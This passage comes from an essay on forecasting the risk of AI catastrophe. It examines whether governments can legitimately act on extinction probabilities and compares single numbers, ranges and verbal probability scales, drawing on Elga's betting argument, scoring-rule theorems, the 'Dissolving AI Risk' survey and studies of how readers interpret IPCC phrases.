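Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus, answers in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that governments have to think about other risks without good reference classes. One is nuclear escalation, for which the only precedents are several close calls and one war in which a country used nuclear weapons. She cites the analyst James Acton, who compares forecasting it to forecasting a modern US election from the results of elections before 1804. Acton still recommends trying, because forecasting leads people to ask what would change the odds, such as a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea. This is a good reason to attempt the forecast,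 but it doesn't make the resulting percentage more reliable.

The lack of evidence also counts against confident reassurance. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and a reader of their essay asks how they can know this if nobody can forecast the risk. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) gives their reasons, for instance that if only a few companies are allowed to build advanced AI, many products will share the same weaknesses and few outsiders will be able to study the models. These reasons may be right, but they too are judgements about an unprecedented situation. The essay also assumes that AI will spread through the economy much as earlier technologies did unless specific evidence shows otherwise, which is a choice of reference class. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of modern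 AI, assess the danger so differently that, as *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) observes, at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong, but their disagreement doesn't show which.

### Forecasts that Narayanan and Kapoor accept

Some people reject probabilities for AI catastrophe altogether. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps speakers' arguments about AI risk, includes two speakers who hold that a probability is valid only if the event has happened before and its mechanisms are known. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, largely agree that a person can assign a probability to a unique event, and they say better evidence could in theory make extinction forecasts usable. They don't object to such forecasts in academic work or in a company's private decisions.

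On the Bayesian view, a probability expresses how strongly someone believes a claim, so it doesn't require a record of similar cases. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this and still ask why a government should act on one person's degree of belief when another's is a hundred times lower. The podcast Doom Debates overlooks this point in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), which accuses them of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian epistemology.

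Narayanan and Kapoor would let governments use forecasts of AI milestones, such as test results or effects on employment. These events happen often enough for forecasters to build a record, and the policies that depend on them usually restrict people less. Narayanan advises LEAP, which collects many forecasts of this kind. He and Kapoor also warn about definitions. When they wrote their essay, more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. They agreed, but only because parity in the question means performance on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. In their view, a machine could pass such exams without being able to replace many workers, so a government can learn little from the forecast.

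### Reasons to expect inflated estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published extinction estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, which makes it easy to fear that the change will be for the worse. Among people who work on AI safety, they say, a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment. They expect some of the same selection among forecasters, many of whom have links to effective altruism. In other fields, experience would correct a shared bias. Election forecasters who always favoured incumbents would be discredited after a few elections, but people who overestimate the risk of extinction get no such correction.

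The XPT gives this argument mixed support. Its experts estimated higher risks than its superforecasters and were far more likely to have attended an effective altruism meetup. Selection could produce this pattern, but so could people concluding on their own that AI is dangerous and then going to such meetups. Links to effective altruism were also uncommon among the superforecasters, whose estimates Narayanan and Kapoor say they would trust more if they had to choose between the two groups.

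Their argument about scoring rules is less convincing. Because the logarithmic score penalises a wrong forecast of zero so heavily, they expect unsure forecasters to answer from the high end of their range. A footnote adds that a forecaster's best answer is the average of the probabilities she considers plausible, although the median may be closer to what people mean by her true belief. If she finds 0.01%, 0.1% and 10% equally plausible, the median is 0.1% and the average is about 3.4%. But the average is the probability she should use to bet on the event, so the scoring rule hasn't inflated her answer.

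The XPT used reciprocal scoring for forecasts about 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that, under this method, people in a future tournament could start from the medians published after the first one, and so agree more closely without having learned anything. titotal describes a similar process in communities that discuss extinction risks. If a prominent thinker says 5%, others adopt 5% as the moderate view. If the thinker had said 0.1%, that could have become the moderate view instead, so copying can preserve a low estimate as easily as a high one.

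Other biases can push estimates up or down. On the high side, titotal describes people who think that modesty forbids very small probabilities. Someone who knows nothing about volcanoes might put the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at 5%, while scientists estimate about 0.007%. On the low side, people tend to expect the future to resemble the present, and some avoid information that might make them feel doomed. Commentators disagree about which way AI companies are biased. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* argues that the companies gain from making their products sound all-powerful before they sell shares to the public. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of downplaying how powerful their systems could become.

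Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the risk. They find these reasons less persuasive, and set them aside because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom must prove their case. Critics who point to biases on both sides therefore have a good answer to the claim that estimates are generally too high. But an estimate with unknown biases in both directions is still unreliable, and these critics haven't explained why a government may restrict people's freedom on the basis of it.

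### Small probabilities and vast losses

The size of the possible loss makes these errors matter more. In a cost-benefit calculation, a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive counts as 80 million deaths, and a 0.01% chance counts as 800,000. Some people also count everyone who might be born in the future. With a thousand trillion future people, a one-in-a-billion risk would count as a million deaths. Preventing extinction would then come before everything else, however unlikely extinction was. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs any earthly sacrifice.

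The Pascal's wager objection works against one-in-a-billion risks, but the XPT experts' median estimate was 3%. Governments build defences against floods with a 1% chance of happening in a given year, and this is not regarded as such a wager. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to a 1% risk of AI catastrophe must therefore be that the number lacks support. They stress this because a 1% risk would be enough to justify far higher spending on safety and perhaps a halt to AI development.

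*AI as Normal Technology* argues that even a perfect estimate of the risk would not be enough to choose a policy, because nobody knows whether some of the proposed policies would reduce the danger or increase it. Limiting advanced AI to a few companies might make a superintelligent system easier to contain, but it could also concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few models. If a government doesn't know whether a policy would raise or lower the risk, it can't justify the policy by showing that the risk is large.

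Some writers try to avoid the multiplication. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calls estimating the probability "a daunting task" and asks instead how high it could be before a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would give up the faster growth that AI might bring. A government would still need to know whether the true risk is above that limit. The essay *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that any credible near-term risk of extinction calls for urgent investigation and precautions. It treats as credible a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will develop technology they can't be confident of surviving. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of this conclusion because they also want more research on AI risks, but they would object to precautions that restricted what people may build or publish.

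### Reasons the public can examine

Narayanan and Kapoor think a government may not restrict anyone because of a forecast that the forecaster refuses to explain. If a forecaster with an excellent record put the risk of extinction at 10%, a gambler might reasonably use the figure without knowing the reasons for it. For governments, they appeal to a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of contested beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials therefore owe the public an explanation, which they can only get from the forecaster. The need is greatest when a policy imposes heavy burdens, mainly on some groups. Their example is a restriction on open models, which anyone can download and modify. Companies and users would have to give up real benefits now because of a speculative future danger.

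Narayanan and Kapoor think this concern helped unite opponents of a 2024 California AI safety bill, which the governor vetoed. Some opponents were companies protecting their own interests, but others, in the pair's experience, thought the state was exceeding its authority because the reasons given for the bill convinced only people who already shared its assumptions. This is the impression of two people on one side of the debate. A review on the legal site Jotwell notes that their argument applies only to overly aggressive safety legislation like this bill, not to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

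The two returned to the subject in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Stephen Downes, who disagrees with the essay, quotes its complaints that extraordinary interventions restrict activity because of anticipated harms, limit the freedom of people who are not directly responsible, and bypass the normal processes of government. Accurate probabilities might help with the first complaint but would not address the other two.

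Hickman also argues that everyone, including Narayanan and Kapoor, has an implicit model of where the world is heading and what calls for intervention. She asks how much they think restrictions would increase the risk, and which "range of possible estimates" their recommended policies suit. A clearer example is in *AI as Normal Technology*, which recommends cautiously promoting competition and open models, while acknowledging that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. A government could sensibly follow this advice only if it thought such an AI fairly unlikely, or expected to have time to change course.

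This is a strong answer to the charge of unreliability, because if officials weigh the risk anyway, keeping their estimate private doesn't make it more accurate. It only partly answers the demand for legitimacy. Publishing a 10% estimate lets the public see what officials assumed, but it doesn't give someone who thinks the risk is one in a million a reason to accept a restriction based on it. Carlsmith's list of premises is more useful here because readers can examine each step, although the probability he assigns to each is still his own judgement.

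Other advocates of regulation answer the legitimacy argument with reasons that don't depend on the chance of extinction. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) points out that leading AI companies are under pressure to outpace their competitors whatever the consequences for society, and are unlikely to pay for the harm their systems cause. People who think AI can't cause extinction can still check and accept both claims. Such reasons support rules on liability or testing more easily than they support a halt to AI development, which advocates usually justify by the possibility of catastrophe.

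Narayanan and Kapoor's principle is also open to question, because it treats leaving AI developers alone as a default that needs no special justification. If the danger is real, it falls on everyone, including people who never agreed to it. A government that permits the risk also acts on a contested belief, that the danger is small enough to tolerate. Better forecasts would not settle whether restricting people requires more justification than failing to protect them, which is a question for political philosophy.

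### Planning for scenarios

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US policy research organisation RAND, suggests another way to use uncertain forecasts. It covers when AGI will arrive and how governments should prepare, and it treats trends in computing power and investment as fairly robust signals and predictions of particular years as weak ones. The report is a broad review of other people's work, and it states that language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) drafted most of the text. The researchers set the direction and checked the claims, and they found invented citations and factual errors in the drafts. They thank Narayanan for his feedback, as well as several forecasters who expect AGI much sooner than he does.

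Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use AGI forecasts to help build scenarios. They want officials to prepare for AI futures that are plausible, serious and neglected, just as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They favour measures that are useful whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050, such as hiring technical experts and learning to test AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor also look for policies that help under many assumptions. Such policies largely answer the legitimacy argument, since people who disagree about AGI can support them for different reasons.

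Planners still need probabilities to decide which scenarios are plausible and how much to spend on each. Leaving the numbers out can also bring back the vague language that Kent's colleagues agreed on in 1951. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for preparing governments for AI, starts from "a real possibility" that within ten years AI will transform society as much as the industrial revolution did. Readers could take this to mean 5% or 50%. Sarma and colleagues want security policy to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared would be worse than preparing too early. They also warn that, taken to extremes, this reasoning could justify almost any amount of spending. Planners need at least a rough probability to decide where to limit that spending.

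Their most useful suggestion is to ask how a policy would change the odds. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a particular action would make it less likely. This matters for extinction forecasts too because, as a commenter on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* points out, some optimistic forecasters probably expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 2% without regulation and 0.2% with it, and thinks there is a 90% chance that governments will regulate. Her overall estimate is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.2%, or 0.38%, which happens to match the superforecasters' median in the XPT. Suppose also that regulation is justified when it cuts the risk by more than 0.5 percentage points. An official who sees only the 0.38% will reject it, because the risk looks too small to cut by that much. By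 the forecaster's own figures, regulation would cut the risk by 1.8 points, so he should adopt it.

Asking for both probabilities avoids this mistake, but someone has to define "without regulation". A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay doubts that anyone can do this for AI, because companies already try to make their systems controllable as part of building a good product. The forecasts would also be hard to check. Once a government regulates, nobody can observe what would have happened if it hadn't, so at most one of the two forecasts can be scored.

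## The case for ranges instead of single numbers

Many philosophers think that forecasters should give a range when the evidence is thin. On their view, someone who answers "10%" when the evidence can't distinguish 5% from 20% claims to know more than she does. Others would keep the single figure and state separately how well the evidence supports it. Either practice would let forecasters estimate distant AI risks without the false precision that worries critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor.

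### Evidence that doesn't point to a number

The philosopher Adam Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, explains the appeal of ranges before arguing against them. If a biased coin has landed heads in 83% of thousands of tosses, an observer should be about 83% confident of heads on the next toss. Someone asked whether the number of people born in 1984 was even has almost no evidence, but 50% is clearly the right answer. Suppose, however, that a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a second tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Neither statistics nor symmetry helps to estimate the probability that the next object will be toothpaste. 54% seems no better an answer than 18% or 91%, and "10% to 80%" feels more honest.

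Elga quotes several philosophers who think this feeling is correct. One of them, James Joyce, holds that imprecise beliefs are "the proper response to unspecific evidence". On this view, even someone with unlimited computing power would be wrong to settle on 54%, because the evidence doesn't favour it over nearby numbers. Joyce represents a belief by the set of probabilities that the evidence leaves open.

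New evidence changes each probability in the set by the usual rules. Suppose someone's set for an AI catastrophe runs from 1% to 20%, and she then sees a result that is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming. The 1% becomes about 4% and the 20% becomes 50%, so her range widens, at least in percentage points. Publishing only the two ends of the set loses information, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* warns. A reader of "1% to 20%" can't tell whether she considers every value in between possible or is undecided between two theories that imply 1% and 20%.

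A range may also show how easily an estimate could change. Imagine two people who each give a 10% chance of catastrophe. One thinks nothing she could learn this year would move her far from 10%. The other finds two theories equally plausible, one implying 1% and the other 19%. An experiment then produces a result that is four times as likely under the second theory. He should now give that theory 80%, which raises his estimate to 0.8 × 19% + 0.2 × 1%, or 15.4%, while hers stays close to 10%. Someone who had heard only "10%" from each would not have expected their estimates to diverge.

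The example doesn't require imprecise probabilities in Joyce's sense, though. The second person has a precise probability for each theory and a precise total, and his "1% to 19%" describes what goes into that total. So people can find ranges useful in reports and still reject the idea that the evidence rules out a single number.

### A separate statement of confidence

Jeffrey Friedman, who led the 2018 study of precision, and the economist Richard Zeckhauser have argued that "confidence" covers three different things: the reliability of the available evidence, the range of opinion that reasonable people could hold, and how much the estimate would change in response to new information. These can vary separately. A forecaster with poor evidence may have no prospect of improving it, or she may expect one experiment next month to settle the question.

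The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, uses separate scales for probability and confidence. The likelihood scale assigns percentages to words, so "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and has no percentages. Authors choose a level by judging the evidence and how much experts agree.

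Someone forecasting AI could follow these examples by writing "10%; informed people give anything from 1% to 30%; results expected next year could move me to 5% or 20%." This takes longer to read than "5% to 20%", but readers don't have to guess whether the range refers to disagreement or to expected revisions. The expected revisions matter to an official who can delay a decision, because the prospect of better information next year may be a reason to wait. An official who must make an irreversible choice today should weigh the outcomes by 10%, however fragile that figure is.

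### Elga's two bets

Elga thinks that a perfectly rational person has a precise probability for every claim. His argument uses two bets on some claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow:

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 |
| Neither bet | $0 | $0 |

A bookmaker offers a woman Bet A and then, immediately after she decides, Bet B. She knows both offers are coming, she cares only about money, and her opinion about H will not change in between. She may reasonably turn down one bet if she is confident about H. Elga argues that turning down both is irrational, because accepting both would leave her $5 better off whether or not H is true.

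Someone with a precise probability *p* for H never makes this mistake. Bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25*p* dollars, which is positive if *p* is below 60%. Bet B has an expected value of 25*p* − 10 dollars, which is positive if *p* is above 40%. Every probability is below 60% or above 40%, so at least one of the bets always has a positive expected value.

Now suppose her probability for H is the range from 10% to 80%. The expected value of Bet A runs from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5, and that of Bet B from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. It seems natural to say she may accept or refuse each bet. But that would allow her to refuse both and give up a certain $5.

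Defenders of ranges could adopt a stricter rule for betting, but Elga considers several and rejects them all. One such rule is to bet according to the middle of the range. Someone whose range has a midpoint of 45% must then value a ticket that pays $100 if a claim is true at exactly $45. But if the evidence is too vague to support a probability of exactly 45%, it seems too vague to justify that exact price as well.

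Under another rule, refusing Bet A narrows her range to between 60% and 80%, so she will then accept Bet B. This makes her opinion about the weather depend on her own choices. Under the same rule, putting on a raincoat would have to make someone more confident of rain.

She could instead keep her range but plan to accept Bet B whenever she has refused Bet A, or judge the two refusals irrational as a sequence. Elga replies that the earlier refusal does not change what Bet B pays, so if she could reasonably refuse Bet B when nobody had offered her Bet A, she can reasonably refuse it now.

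### Replies to Elga

Isaac Levi, another defender of imprecise probabilities, had already accepted that a rational person may refuse both bets, the conclusion Elga finds absurd. According to Levi, she doesn't have to rely on the same probability in two separate decisions. Elga admits he has no further argument against this. He asks readers to picture someone who cares only about money and knowingly passes up $5, and trusts them to agree that she has made a mistake.

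A more damaging reply concerns a rule that Elga had wrongly dismissed. The rule is to calculate each option's expected value using the probability in the range that is least favourable to it, then choose the option with the highest result. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) concedes that someone who follows this rule and thinks ahead will take both bets. If she has accepted Bet A, adding Bet B guarantees her $5, whereas stopping there could have a negative expected value. If she has refused Bet A, she will refuse Bet B as too risky on its own and end up with nothing. She can foresee this, so she accepts Bet A to secure the $5.

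The midpoint rule has its own disadvantages. Elga points out that it sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information, which would be awkward in AI policy, where most people on every side want more research. In the same errata, he also reports a finding by the philosopher Sarah Moss that someone who follows the rule can make a pattern of bets that no rational person with precise probabilities would make.

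Other philosophers object to what Elga assumes about rational choice. Bradley and Steele argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) that his assumptions are too strong and that someone with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler replies in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Elga has given no reason to prefer his principle to a slightly weaker one. Moss claims in *Credal Dilemmas* (2014) that decisions made over time are instead evidence for imprecise beliefs.

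The argument has practical consequences for people who try to do good in the very long run, some of whom have argued that the probabilities are too imprecise to justify an impartial altruist in preferring any action to any other. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, an Effective Altruism Forum post with the same title as Elga's paper, rejects this reasoning because its writer agrees with Elga.

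Elga's argument applies only to perfectly rational people, so even if he is right, it doesn't rule out most published ranges about AI. A forecaster who writes "5% to 20%" because she hasn't had time to work out a better answer makes no claim about ideal rationality. Elga also allows two rational people with the same evidence to hold different precise probabilities, so a panel's spread of opinion is consistent with his view. His example of the bets is more useful as a warning to people who use ranges. An official who treats every option as acceptable whenever the range is wide may reject several measures one by one, even though adopting them all would certainly have been worthwhile.

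### Why ranges are hard to score

The Brier and logarithmic scores reward forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. A similar rule for ranges would reward forecasters for reporting the range they believe. In 2012 the statisticians Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no such rule exists if the score must be a single real number that depends only on the forecast and the outcome and changes smoothly with the forecast.

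The Brier score illustrates the difficulty of scoring ranges. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) uses the example of a forecaster who puts the chance of rain between 50% and 70%. A single forecast of 60% gets a Brier penalty of 0.16 if it rains and 0.36 if it doesn't. If the range gets penalties of 0.17 and 0.37 under a new rule, the forecaster will always do better by saying "60%". If it gets 0.15 and 0.35, nobody should say "60%", even people who believe exactly that. Changing the balance between the two penalties doesn't help. For example, penalties of 0.20 and 0.30 would make the range better than a forecast of 55%, which gets 0.2025 and 0.3025.

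As a single forecast moves from 0% to 100%, its two penalties trace an unbroken curve on a graph. The range's pair of penalties must lie above this curve, below it or on it. If the pair lies above the curve, some single number beats the range whatever the weather. If it lies below, the range beats some single number whatever the weather, so people who believe that number have a reason to report the range instead. If it lies on the curve, the range gets the same penalties as some single number, so the forecaster gains nothing by reporting the range.

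Each condition of the theorem rules out a way to avoid its conclusion. If scores could jump, the curve would have gaps in which the range might fit. If scores didn't have to be single numbers, two forecasts might not be comparable. A rule could also depend on more than the forecast and the outcome, and some researchers have since built rules that depend on the decision the forecast is meant to inform.

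The result is a problem for Joyce in particular, because he also thinks that whether a belief is rational depends on how close it is to the truth. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that he can't keep both this view and his defence of imprecise beliefs.

Schervish and Seidenfeld have since found a partial way round their own theorem. In *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2025), they keep an ordinary scoring rule for single numbers and ask which single forecasts a person with a range would find acceptable. The answer depends on how she makes decisions:

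- If she accepts any forecast that is best according to at least one probability in her set, the acceptable forecasts are exactly her set.
- If she rules out a forecast only when some rival has a better expected score under every probability in the set, the acceptable forecasts also fill any gaps in it.
- If she chooses the forecast with the best worst-case expected score, she gives only one number. Under the Brier score this is 50% if her range includes 50%, and otherwise the end of the range nearest to 50%.

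The last rule would badly mislead readers of AI forecasts. Someone whose range is 1% to 20% would answer "20%", and someone whose range is 10% to 80% would answer "50%". The first rule recovers the whole range only if the forecaster lists every forecast she finds acceptable instead of submitting a single number. The method also doesn't reward a narrow range over a wide one.

### Wide ranges protect their authors

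Schervish and colleagues also describe a bookmaker who has to name a single price for a ticket that pays 1 if an event happens. A gambler may then buy tickets from him or sell them to him at that price. If the gambler already knows the outcome, the bookmaker loses money at any price strictly between 0 and 1. But if the bookmaker may name one price at which he buys and a higher one at which he sells, he can offer to buy at 0 and sell at 1. He will then never lose or gain anything, and nobody can learn what he believes from his prices.

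A forecaster who expects criticism from better-informed people is in a similar position. If she puts the risk of extinction from AI at "0.01% to 30%", she can claim to have been right whether a sceptic or a pessimist makes a good argument. An official with a decision to make learns almost nothing from this range, because the upper end is 3,000 times the lower. He also can't tell a cautious expert from someone who has never studied the subject, since both can give the same range. Forecasters who give intervals for dates and quantities usually make them too narrow instead, but in those cases the outcome can show the error.

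Readers can protect themselves by asking the forecaster for the single probability she would bet on, along with the range. If she refuses to name one, they can ask which decisions her range rules out, since a range of 0% to 100% rules out none.

### Choosing when the range crosses the threshold

Consider a safety measure that costs 5 units and would certainly prevent a loss of 100. It is worth its cost if the probability of the loss is above 5%. A range of 6% to 20% would settle the matter in favour of the measure and a range of 1% to 4% would settle it against, so in these cases nobody needs a more exact figure. But with a range of 1% to 20%, the expected benefit after costs is anything from −4 to +15. The official needs a further rule:

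| Rule | What it compares with the cost of 5 | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Use the highest probability | expected loss of 20 | adopt |
| Use the lowest probability | expected loss of 1 | decline |
| Use the midpoint, 10.5% | expected loss of 10.5 | adopt |
| Use the geometric mean of the two ends, 4.5% | expected loss of 4.5 | decline |

He might also choose the option that limits his possible regret. Adopting the measure wastes at most 4 units in expectation, and declining it gives up as many as 15, so by this rule he adopts it.

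All these rules start from the same range, so the decision depends on values and habits that the forecaster never stated. An official who thinks that advocates of regulation must prove their case will lean towards the lowest probability, and one who wants to guard against disaster will lean towards the highest. The second approach gives a great deal of power to whoever sets the top of the range. An adviser can reverse the decision by raising the top from 4% to 6%, even if he considers 6% barely credible.

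### Two averages

The official could avoid these rules if he were willing to say how credible each probability in the range is. Suppose he finds two models of AI risk equally credible, and one gives a 0.1% chance of catastrophe while the other gives 30%. The *arithmetic mean*, which is half the sum, is about 15%. The *geometric mean*, which is the square root of the product, is about 1.7%. He would adopt the measure that costs 5 and prevents a loss of 100 if he used the arithmetic mean, but not if he used the geometric mean.

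An expected-value decision needs the arithmetic mean. Suppose 2,000 societies each face the official's choice, with the first model true in 1,000 of them and the second in the other 1,000. If they all decline the measure, about 1 catastrophe will happen in the first group and 300 in the second, so 15% of the 2,000 societies will have one. At 100 units each, the 301 catastrophes would cause losses of 30,100, while the measure would have cost 10,000 in total.

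The geometric mean also produces inconsistent probabilities. If the probability of catastrophe is 0.1% under one model and 30% under the other, the probabilities of no catastrophe are 99.9% and 70%, and their geometric mean is about 84%. Adding the 1.7% for catastrophe makes about 85%, but the total should be 100% because one of the two must happen. Forecasters can avoid this by taking the geometric mean of the odds instead. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen. This method gives 2.0% for catastrophe and 98.0% for no catastrophe, which is consistent, but 2.0% is far too low for the official's decision.

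Theoretical and empirical arguments support averaging odds when several equally informed people give different forecasts. The result is a new estimate drawn from their opinions. But the official has already decided how credible each model is and only needs to know what his own beliefs imply, so averaging odds doesn't answer his question.

### The essay "'Dissolving' AI Risk"

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* shows how much can depend on the choice of average. The essay was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable fund seeking arguments that would change its mind about AI. The fund put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if AGI is invented, and treated a fall to 3% as a major change. The essay's headline estimate for a catastrophe caused by an out-of-control AGI is 1.6%.

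In one survey, 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk gave probabilities for six steps adapted from Carlsmith's list of premises. Multiplying the average answers gave an overall risk of 18.7%, while direct estimates of the overall risk averaged 23.2%.

He then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why we see no alien civilisations. For each of the six questions, a computer picked one person's answer at random. It then multiplied the six answers to get a risk, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the risks were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or more. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of these risks, calculated from odds.

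The results cluster at the low end because a single low answer makes the whole product low. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and an answer of 100% at the last step leaves the product unchanged. titotal notes more generally that when people multiply many uncertain numbers, the results tend to spread over several orders of magnitude.

But this spread doesn't lower the expected risk. Suppose an argument has two steps, and at each step half of the respondents give 10% and half give 90%. If a computer independently picks a random answer for each step and multiplies the two, the result is equally likely to be 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%. Three of the four results are below 10% and their geometric mean is 9%, but their arithmetic mean is 25%, the same as multiplying the average answers (50% × 50%).

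Commenters on the essay noticed that this holds for its own data. The arithmetic mean of the 5,000 results was 9.65%, and when the author averaged the answers to each question arithmetically and multiplied the averages, he got 9.74%. The small difference probably comes from missing answers. The 18.7% was higher because he had averaged the odds at each step, which gives extra weight to answers near 100%. So the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from averaging odds after the multiplication instead of before it. With arithmetic means the order hardly matters, and the estimate is a little under 10% either way. (The essay itself guesses that a simple average would be "perhaps around 15%".)

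The 1.6% is also sensitive to a few extreme respondents. When the author removed the most extreme answers to each question, as a commenter had suggested, the geometric mean rose to around 7%.

Picking each answer independently also ignores links between a person's answers, as the author acknowledges. Someone who thinks AI will be easy to align may also think it will be easy to contain. In the two-step example, if everyone who gives 10% at the first step also gives 10% at the second, the only results are 1% and 81%, and their average is 41% instead of 25%. titotal gives a real case from 2015, when the election forecaster Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at 2% by assuming he had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Silver later admitted that the estimate was far too low, and titotal thinks his most likely mistake was ignoring how closely success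 at one stage was linked to success at the next.

In reply to his critics, the author said that he cared more about the distribution than about any average of it. He argued that if some possible worlds are nearly safe and others very dangerous, funders should spend more on finding out which kind we live in. The official with two models can calculate how much finding out would be worth to him, which he could not do from a single estimate of 15%. If he adopts the measure without knowing which model is true, it costs him 5 units. If he could find out first, he would adopt it only under the 30% model. His expected loss would then be 5 units half the time and 0.1 the other half, for an average of 2.55. Knowing which model is true is therefore worth up to 2.45 units to him, almost half the cost of the measure.

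The survey, however, may not measure that kind of uncertainty. One commenter compared two people who both answer 50%. The first thinks survival depends on pure luck. The second thinks alignment is either very easy, with a 1% risk, or very hard, with a 99% risk, but doesn't know which. Research could help the second person find out which strategy to follow, but would help the first much less. Both give the survey the same answer, so 42 single figures per question can't show how many respondents resemble either of them. The 5,000 simulated risks mostly reflect disagreement among respondents. A funder who wants to know what research could reveal would have to ask each respondent what they expect to learn and how far it would move their estimate.

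## How readers understand numbers, ranges and probability words

People who favour explicit numbers expect readers to understand "90%" as the writer meant it and to misread "very likely". Narayanan and Kapoor expect readers to give a number more authority than it deserves, which could make officials too quick to act on it. People who favour ranges expect someone who reads "5% to 20%" to see roughly how unsure the forecaster is. Researchers have tested these expectations with statements about climate change, military operations and health risks. None of these experiments used a forecast about AI, and most used probabilities far larger than the XPT's estimates for extinction.

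### Readers of the IPCC's phrases

The IPCC defines "very likely" as a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" as one below 10%. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues showed people sentences from its reports and asked what probability each phrase stood for. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) describes the first of these experiments, from 2009. Some participants saw only the sentences, others could also look up the IPCC's definitions in a table, and a third group saw the percentage beside the phrase, as in "very likely [90% chance or greater]". The third group's answers were closest to the IPCC's definitions, while the other groups' answers were nearer to 50%.

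Budescu's team later repeated the experiment in 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants read, for example, that heat waves and heavy rain would very likely become more frequent. The vast majority took this to mean a probability of around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that 27% of about 10,000 participants read the phrases as the IPCC intended, and that adding the percentages raised this to 40%. The percentages helped most with the extreme phrases, where the rate of correct readings doubled.

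The numbers helped, but most participants still gave a wrong answer with the right one printed in front of them. Some may have given their own opinion of the climate claim instead of the IPCC's. One of the researchers said that people's opinions influenced what they perceived. Language or culture also matters, since *Lost in translation?* found that Chinese readers' interpretations were much further from the IPCC's definitions than British readers' were.

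IPCC authors disagreed about whether to change anything. N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft a summary for policymakers, told the news site SciDev.Net (Verma, Howgego and Padma) that officials from 195 countries had understood the phrases and raised no serious objection. But Sherman Kent's colleagues didn't object to "a serious possibility" either, because none of them had noticed that they disagreed about what it meant. Budescu (2016) proposed to the IPCC that authors print a range next to each phrase and narrow it where the data allow, for example "Likely (65%–75%)".

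### Scales fitted to readers

An organisation could also redefine its phrases to match what readers already take them to mean. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, tried two ways of doing this with answers from about 340 Americans. The first uses only people's best estimates and puts the boundary between two phrases where the distributions of their estimates cross. The second uses each person's lowest, best and highest values to draw a curve showing how well each probability fits a phrase. It then averages the curves across people and assigns each probability to the phrase that fits it best.

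| Phrase | IPCC's definition | Band from best estimates | Band from averaged curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| very likely | over 90% | 65–100% | 75–100% |
| likely | over 66% | 45–65% | 40–75% |
| unlikely | under 33% | 15–45% | 15–40% |
| very unlikely | under 10% | 0–15% | 0–15% |

The researchers then checked these bands against answers from about 170 British and 200 Australian participants. Only 27% of the British answers and 25% of the Australian ones fell within the IPCC's definitions, although everyone could look those up. The bands from averaged curves contained 50% and 45%, and the bands from best estimates contained 44% and 41%. (The article's text gives slightly lower averages than its table.)

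Part of this improvement comes from widening the extreme bands. The new "very likely" covers at least 25 percentage points, up from ten, so more answers fall inside it but readers learn less from it. This is a serious drawback for rare disasters. If "very unlikely" means anything from 0% to 15%, it covers the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by AI, the experts' 3%, and the 12% that a quarter of the experts reached or exceeded.

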